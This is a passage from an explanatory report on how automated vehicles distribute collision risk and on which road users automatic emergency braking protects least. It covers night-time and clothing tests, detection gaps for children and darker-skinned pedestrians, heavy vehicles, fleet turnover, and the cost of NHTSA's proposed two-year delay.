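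Geisslinger's weights and Mobileye's assumptions are numbers that an inspector could ask to see. Software trained end to end instead uses a neural network to turn sensor data directly into a path or steering and braking commands. The network has a huge number of internal values, none labelled as the weight on a cyclist's safety.

Engineers still influence how a learning system distributes risk. Roff argues that the important ethical choices lie in the objectives they give it. If they train it with rewards, they have to decide how heavily to penalize a near miss relative to the reward for arriving sooner. If they train it to imitate human drivers, their choice of drivers matters instead, since a network that learns from people who pass close to cyclists will probably do the same.

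An inspector could ask for the rewards or the training data, but could not fully predict from either what the car will do. As Roff warns, a learning system may behave unexpectedly in a situation it has never encountered.

Testing the behaviour directly would be more reliable. An inspector could run thousands of simulated overtakes, change only the position of the cyclist or the oncoming traffic, and record the gap the car leaves. If the car regularly chose paths like A over paths like B, it would be acting as if total risk mattered far more than equality, whether or not any engineer intended that. However, the pattern may not hold outside the situations tested.

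A company can also have a separate program check each path against a fixed rule, such as a minimum distance from cyclists, before the car follows it. Inspectors can read that rule even if they cannot interpret the network. The check would prevent the worst choices, but it would not show how the car chooses among the paths that pass.

Planners with visible formulas can also be only partly inspected. Geisslinger's planner uses a neural network to predict where other people will go, and a wrong prediction can matter more than any of the weights. A planner that relied on the predictions Uber's software made in Tempe would have estimated Herzberg's risk as close to zero, so even a very high weight on her safety would have made little difference. Weights also make little difference for anyone the sensors fail to detect, and some systems detect certain groups of people less reliably than others.

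### Who should set the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues think the weights and the maximum acceptable risk should come from a social consensus, and that countries or individual users may want different values. They did not recommend particular values.

For now, manufacturers mostly decide how their software divides collision risk. They understand the software best, but they also earn their money from the people inside the car. Shalev-Shwartz told Berk that Mobileye's software can suit different driving styles, so a sports car could drive more aggressively than a minivan. A buyer who pays for aggressive driving gets the excitement, but some of the extra risk falls on people who had no part in the purchase. In 2024, an industry analyst told Berk that nothing prevented companies from letting their cars favour others in the same fleet. Shalev-Shwartz thinks cars should treat each other equally,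 whoever owns them.

Letting owners choose would make this worse. The surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that most owners would protect themselves, though they want others to be less selfish. In the example, a self-protective owner would pick path A, and the cyclist would have no say. Owners may reasonably choose how gently their car accelerates or whether it takes a scenic route, since those choices mostly affect themselves. An owner who knowingly selected a setting that endangered others might also share the blame after a crash, which gives a cautious buyer another reason not to want the option.

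Voters have a better claim, because everyone uses the roads. But few people could give a considered opinion on whether average risk should count five or fifteen times as much as equality. A majority that mostly travels by car could also vote to shift risk onto cyclists. The Moral Machine shows how easily a popular preference, such as saving the young, can conflict with a constitutional principle. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes proposals to combine the public's moral intuitions with expert judgement. This would help with the technical difficulty, but someone would still have to decide when the two disagree.

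Regulators are best placed to set limits, because they can protect people who are neither customers nor a majority. They can do this without choosing every weight. In the example, a maximum individual risk of 0.015 would rule out path A and allow path B, without requiring agreement on how to balance total risk against equality. Manufacturers could then compete on speed and comfort within the limit. Regulators would need to check companies' risk estimates, since a company could appear to meet the limit by using an optimistic prediction model.

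The public's dislike of laws that force cars to sacrifice their passengers may be less of an obstacle than the surveys suggest. As Geisslinger and colleagues point out, speed limits and rules on safe distances already set how much risk is acceptable in exchange for faster travel. A rule that self-driving cars must slow down behind a cyclist until they can leave a wide gap would do the same. It would delay passengers by a few seconds, usually without making them less safe. An inspector could check compliance by measuring the gap, even if the car's software contained no weight that anyone could read.

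## Who automatic braking protects least

A car cannot avoid people its sensors miss, however carefully engineers program it to share out risk. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) also does nothing for someone in the path of a car that lacks it. In the United States, AEB prevents about half of rear-end crashes. It prevents a much smaller share of pedestrian crashes, and the main study of lighting conditions found no benefit for pedestrians on unlit roads at night.

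### Rear-end crashes and pedestrian crashes

The newest American estimates come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which NHTSA and eleven carmakers pool their data. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, analyses the data. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states.

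| Severity of crash | Fewer rear-end crashes with AEB | Fewer crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users with pedestrian AEB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2), injury crashes only |
| Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) |
| Serious injury or death | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |

The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals. They are much wider for pedestrian AEB because the data contain far fewer of those crashes.

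Police reports do not show how many miles a car travelled without crashing, so the researchers needed another way to allow for how much people drive. They counted how often cars were hit from behind, which should depend on time spent in traffic and not on whether the car has AEB. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same data, gives the counts:

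| | Hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Hit from behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars with pedestrian AEB | 4,168 | 290,485 |
| Cars without it | 12,883 | 660,072 |

Cars with pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) hit 1.43 people for every 100 times they were hit from behind, compared with 1.95 for cars without it. That is a reduction of 26 per cent, but the estimated reduction after statistical adjustment was only 9 per cent. Newer cars are more likely to have pedestrian AEB, and they also crash less for other reasons, so part of the raw difference comes from other improvements.

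The adjustment is uncertain. Hardly any recent cars lack AEB, so for model years from 2020 the researchers assumed that the general improvement in new cars had continued at its earlier pace. The method would also overstate the benefit if false activation caused cars with AEB to be hit from behind more often.

An older study by Jessica Cicchino of IIHS, the insurer-funded research body, found a much larger effect on pedestrian crashes. Pedestrian AEB reduced them by 27 per cent, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022). Cicchino examined nearly 1,500 crashes involving cars from model years 2017 to 2020. She used models on which the system was optional, according to the abstract of her study, *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*. This avoids comparing new models with old ones, but buyers who pay extra for a safety feature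 may also drive more carefully.

The gap between the two results is probably too large to be due to chance. PARTS also counted cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, whom some systems are not designed to detect, and this would lower its estimate. It covered more than ten times as many crashes, so its figure deserves more weight for the current fleet, while Cicchino's may be closer for pedestrians alone. Neither study had data on whether the driver had switched the system off.

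### After dark

Cicchino had lighting data for nearly 650 crashes. Pedestrian AEB reduced the odds of a crash by 32 per cent in daylight and 33 per cent on lit roads at night, dawn or dusk, but made no difference on unlit roads at night.

About three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen at night. More than a third happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). AASHTO Journal, a publication of American state transport officials, reports 7,314 pedestrian deaths for 2023, and a third of that is more than 2,400 people.

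If pedestrian AEB prevented no deaths on unlit roads and a third of those everywhere else, it would prevent about 22 per cent overall. The real share would be lower, because Cicchino also found no reduction on roads with limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, or when the car was turning. But her study had so few crashes in each group that it could have missed a small benefit in the dark. PARTS found no difference between light and dark for pedestrian AEB, but acknowledges it may have had too little data to detect one.

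Cameras need light, and adding radar does not always make automatic braking work well in the dark. IIHS described night tests of eight small SUVs in 2022. The Volkswagen Taos, which used only radar, performed as well in the dark as in daylight, but its daylight performance was the worst of the eight. The two best cars at night had both radar and a camera, but three others with both did no better than the two with only cameras. Good headlights did not reliably help either.

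Later that year, IIHS began publishing night ratings. Its *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports that only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating. Carmakers' systems have improved since then. *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), by the American motoring organisation AAA, repeated a 2019 test in which every night run had ended in a collision. This time, four cars from model years 2024 and 2025 avoided the dummy in 60 per cent of night runs.

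AAA's cars drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult dummy crossing a straight, dry road. Many drivers go much faster on unlit roads. A car that takes 1.17 seconds to reach full braking, the median in Taylor's daylight tests, needs about 21 metres to stop from 25 mph and 49 metres from 45 mph (72 km/h), so at the higher speed its sensors would have to recognise a pedestrian more than twice as far away.

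That helps to explain why 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact in NHTSA's preliminary tests at high speed and in low light. Jacob (2026) reports in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* that the tests were part of the New Car Assessment Program, which rates cars for buyers. The finding is better evidence that problems remain than of how large they are, because "not consistently" could describe a car that fails one run in five or four in five.

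### Reflective clothing

People who walk or work on roads at night often wear reflective clothing so that drivers can see them. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested whether this clothing also helps AEB. They drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy, varying its outfit and the level of lighting.

The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 per cent of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reductions with low-beam headlights. The three figures in each cell are for a crosswalk with no lighting, with 10 lux and with the federally recommended 20 lux.

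| Dummy's clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0%, 9%, 39% | 30%, 31%, 84% |
| White | 0%, 95%, 62% | 38%, 33%, 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0%, 0%, 0% | 53%, 58%, 62% |
| Reflective strips on limbs and joints | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

Drivers quickly recognise moving reflective strips on a person's arms and legs as someone walking, but neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all in response to them. Road workers' clothing has a similar pattern, so people whose jobs put them closest to traffic may get the least help from these systems.

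The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in every run but one, and in that run it slowed by 82 per cent. Equipment already on sale can therefore solve the problem. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the other cars' hardware may be inadequate, or their detection software may be "too brittle" to handle variations in people's appearance at night.

AAA also tested high-visibility clothing. In daylight its cars avoided the dummy in 95 per cent of runs, but at night the clothing improved some cars' performance and stopped others from detecting the dummy at all. The two studies covered only seven cars, too few to show how common the fault is. Reflective clothing is still worth wearing, because in most emergencies the driver can brake too, and a driver who sees a pedestrian early may not need AEB.

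### Children and people with darker skin

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern tested standard image-recognition models on American street scenes. The models were about five percentage points less accurate at detecting pedestrians with darker skin than those with lighter skin. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for the time of day and for partly hidden pedestrians.

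Li, Chen and colleagues found a larger difference by age when they ran eight pedestrian detectors on thousands of labelled street images for *Bias Behind the Wheel*, first released in 2023. The detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. An early version also reported a gap of about 7.5 points between people with light and dark skin, but the later version emphasises age.

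Size probably explains part of the difference for children. In a camera image, a 1.2-metre child 20.6 metres away appears as tall as a 1.75-metre adult 30 metres away. If a detector needs a person to fill a certain height in the image, a car travelling at 50 km/h will detect the child about 0.7 seconds later than the adult. In the first section's example of a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, the whole margin for reacting was 0.93 seconds.

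These results do not transfer directly to production cars. The researchers tested publicly available detectors on single images, while a production car takes many images a second, may also have radar, and uses software trained on the manufacturer's own data. If a detector missed a child in 40 per cent of images and each miss were independent, the chance of missing the child in five images in a row would be only 1 per cent. But misses are rarely independent, because whatever makes a child hard to recognise in one image is usually still there in the next.

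The IIHS ratings offer some reassurance about age, since the standard tests include both child and adult dummies, but little about skin tone. Carmakers do not normally publish detection rates by age or skin tone, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gaps persist in production cars. The clothing tests are a reason to check, because they show that production systems can fail when only a person's appearance changes. A track test could hold speed, lighting and clothing constant and vary the dummy's height or skin tone.

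### Cyclists, scooter riders, motorcyclists and wheelchair users

A car that passes a test with a walking dummy may still have trouble with someone who moves differently. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h takes 1.8 seconds to cover the last 2.5 metres into a car's path, while a cyclist at 15 km/h takes 0.6 seconds. Software that brakes just in time for the pedestrian would brake too late for the cyclist.

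Someone on an electric scooter stands upright like a pedestrian but travels at the speed of a bicycle. If software classifies a rider going at 20 km/h as a pedestrian and predicts a walking pace, the rider's predicted position will be wrong by more than four metres after one second. Uber's software made a similar error in Tempe when it predicted Elaine Herzberg's path based on the wrong class of object.

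Wheelchair users are at a disadvantage because they are lower than most standing adults, and they do not swing their legs as a walking dummy does. It is hard to tell from real crashes how well AEB protects them, because PARTS groups them with scooter riders, cyclists and pedestrians. An average reduction of 8.5 per cent could include a larger benefit for pedestrians and none for wheelchair users. PARTS says researchers need to learn more about which systems can detect cyclists and scooter riders.

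PARTS found AEB less effective at preventing rear-end crashes when the vehicle in front was a motorcycle, a bus or a large truck. The samples were small, and poor detection may not be the only reason, because motorcyclists ride differently from how people drive cars. But a motorcyclist hit from behind has no bodywork to absorb the impact, so a missed detection is likely to do more harm than it would to someone in a car.

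Regulators and rating organisations have added these road users to their tests late or not at all. The American AEB standard tests cars against other vehicles and walking pedestrians, but not cyclists, motorcyclists or wheelchair users. European law added cyclists in 2026, two years after it first required AEB on all new cars. IIHS now uses a test that includes motorcycles and semi-trailers, according to WTKR's *IIHS announces 2026 top safety awards with stricter crash requirements*. Because carmakers design for the tests, adding a type of road user to a test can improve protection before the law requires it.

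### Vans and heavy pickups

A pedestrian's protection also depends on the type of vehicle approaching. PARTS found that AEB was about 4 per cent less effective at preventing rear-end crashes for each extra 1,000 pounds (454 kg) of vehicle weight, and that it was less effective in full-size pickups. Weight may not be the cause, since heavy vehicles also differ in design and use. A heavier vehicle also has more kinetic energy at a given speed, so the vehicles in which AEB works least well can do more damage.

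In October 2026 IIHS published its first crash-avoidance ratings for cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups, using the same tests as for cars. Jalopnik's *IIHS Launches New Attack In War* lists the results for pedestrians:

| Rating | Vehicles |
| --- | --- |
| Good | Chevrolet BrightDrop 400, Rivian RCV-Delivery 500 |
| Acceptable | Mercedes-Benz Sprinter, Ford F-350, Ram 3500 |
| Marginal | Ford Transit, Ram ProMaster, Chevrolet Silverado 3500HD, GMC Sierra 3500 |
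| Poor | Chevrolet Express 2500, GMC Savana 2500 |

Two delivery vans earned the top rating, so a van's shape and size do not prevent good performance. However, many federal safety standards for passenger vehicles do not apply to delivery vans and larger work pickups (IIHS, 2026). The American AEB standard covers only vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg). Delivery vans stop and start among pedestrians on residential streets all day, so a weak system in a van may matter more than the same system in a car that mostly uses motorways.

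### How long old cars stay in use

The 20 manufacturers that promised in 2016 to fit automatic emergency braking (AEB) now fit it to nearly all their new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds for the U.S. market, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

S&P Global Mobility, which analyses the car market, put the average age of American cars and light trucks at 12.8 years in 2025. Americans own about 290 million of them and buy roughly 16 million new ones a year. Even if every new one replaced an old one, replacing them all would take about 18 years. Some cars last much longer than that, so a feature that becomes standard today will still be missing from part of the fleet in the late 2040s.

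This slow turnover makes it hard to credit AEB with sudden improvements in national figures. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that American pedestrian deaths fell more in the first half of 2025 than in any year since the Governors Highway Safety Association began counting 15 years earlier. The accompanying report said pedestrian AEB can help, but did not directly attribute the fall to any cause.

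AEB probably accounts for only a small part of it. If the share of cars with pedestrian AEB rises by six percentage points in a year and the system prevents 8.5 per cent of deaths, the total falls by about 0.5 per cent. Even with Cicchino's figure of 27 per cent, the total would fall by only 1.6 per cent.

### Second-hand buyers and poorer countries

Someone who buys a 12-year-old car in 2026 gets a model from about 2014, before the carmakers made their promise. A slightly newer car may have AEB, but an older version. That older version is still well worth having. PARTS found that AEB prevented 45.5 per cent of rear-end crashes in cars from 2015 to 2017, compared with 51.6 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023.

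Second-hand buyers may also struggle to find out what kind of automatic braking a car has. Consumer Reports' *Guide to Automatic Emergency Braking* lists the names manufacturers have used for these systems, including four for Chevrolet. Hyundai sold "forward collision avoidance assist" both with and without pedestrian detection, so a buyer who recognises the name may still not know whether the car will brake for a person. Some systems work only at city speeds.

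Pedestrians cannot choose what equipment the cars around them have. Someone walking in an area where most cars are old gets less protection from AEB than someone walking where most are new. Richer households buy more new cars, so pedestrian AEB probably benefits pedestrians in poorer areas later.

The same difference exists on a larger scale between countries. UN Regulation No. 152 does not make AEB compulsory, so a manufacturer can fit it to a model in Europe and sell that model without it elsewhere if national law allows. Many lower-income countries also import large numbers of used cars, which have the safety equipment that was common when they were new.

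About nine in ten road deaths happen in low- and middle-income countries, according to the World Health Organization. Traffic there often includes more motorcycles and pedestrians than in America, and roads may have poor markings and lighting. AEB performs less well or has had less testing in these conditions, so fitting the systems sold in America would probably save fewer lives there than the American rear-end figures suggest.

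### Who pays and who benefits

A buyer's pedestrian AEB protects other people. Economists call this an external benefit, and markets tend to provide too little of anything that has one. Suppose a better night sensor would add $50 to the price of a car and prevent $200 of expected harm over the car's lifetime, $180 of it to pedestrians. The sensor is worth fitting, but a buyer who considers only the remaining $20 would not pay for it.

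The incentive is different for rear-end crashes, because the buyer avoids damage to their own car and injury to themselves. This may help explain why AEB that brakes for vehicles is more mature. Most of the gap in effectiveness could still have technical causes, since a pedestrian is smaller than a car, harder to see at night and less predictable.

Buyers do have some reasons to pay for pedestrian protection. Most people would go to great lengths to avoid killing someone, and a driver who injures a pedestrian may face a lawsuit or prosecution. PARTS cites research in which some driver-assistance systems reduced claims for injuries to other people by up to 24 per cent. If insurers pass on the saving through lower premiums, owners also benefit financially from protecting others.

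Ratings can also make pedestrian protection a selling point. In 2019 IIHS began requiring good pedestrian AEB for its main safety awards. Then, three in five of the vehicles it tested offered the system and one in five earned the highest rating. Two years later, nearly nine in ten new models offered it, and nearly half of the systems tested earned that rating. Carmakers might have made some of these improvements anyway, but the speed of the change suggests the awards helped.

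NHTSA is now trying something similar for collisions in which the car fails to stop. In September 2026 it published its first ratings of how well the fronts of cars protect a pedestrian's head and legs. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that 102 models from 10 manufacturers passed, but its summary lists no failures. The agency's ratings for model year 2027 also cover pedestrian AEB. It had planned these changes for 2026 models but postponed them by a year (NHTSA, 2025).

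Price is a smaller obstacle for new-car buyers than the theory might suggest. The president of IIHS told WTKR that more than a dozen models with the institute's highest award start below $30,000, while the average new car costs about $50,000. The car that came close to meeting the whole American AEB standard in NHTSA's 2023 tests also cost less than average. NHTSA estimates the standard's cost at $354 million a year, which is about $22 per new vehicle.

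At that price, it makes little sense to treat pedestrian protection as an optional luxury. Requiring it on every new car solves the problem of external benefits, because no manufacturer can undercut its competitors by leaving it out. People who cannot afford a new car will not benefit from the requirement until the equipment reaches the second-hand market.

### What a two-year delay would cost

NHTSA's proposed two-year delay to its automatic emergency braking standard could lead to about 724 more deaths in total, but few of them would occur in the first two years.

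To see why, suppose that no cars meet the standard before the deadline, that all new ones do afterwards, and that one-twentieth of the fleet is replaced each year. If the whole fleet would save 362 lives a year, each twentieth saves about 18. The following table shows how many more people would die with a deadline of September 2031 than with one of September 2029:

| Years after September 2029 | Extra deaths per year | Extra deaths in the period |
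| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 9, then 27 | 36 |
| 3 to 5 | 36 | 109 |
| 6 to 20 | 36 | 543 |
| 21 and 22 | 27, then 9 | 36 |
| Total | | 724 |

At first the delay has little effect because few cars would have met the standard anyway. After that, the fleet stays two years behind where it would have been, with an extra tenth of its cars below the standard, until the last of those cars leaves the road in 2051. If drivers replaced their cars faster, the deaths would come sooner, but the total would stay the same. The annual loss would also be somewhat higher in the early years than the table shows, because people drive new cars more than old ones.

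The estimate depends more heavily on what carmakers do without a legal deadline. If half of the new cars sold in those two years met the standard voluntarily, the total would fall to 362. Improvements short of the full standard, such as more reliable braking at night, would also reduce the total.
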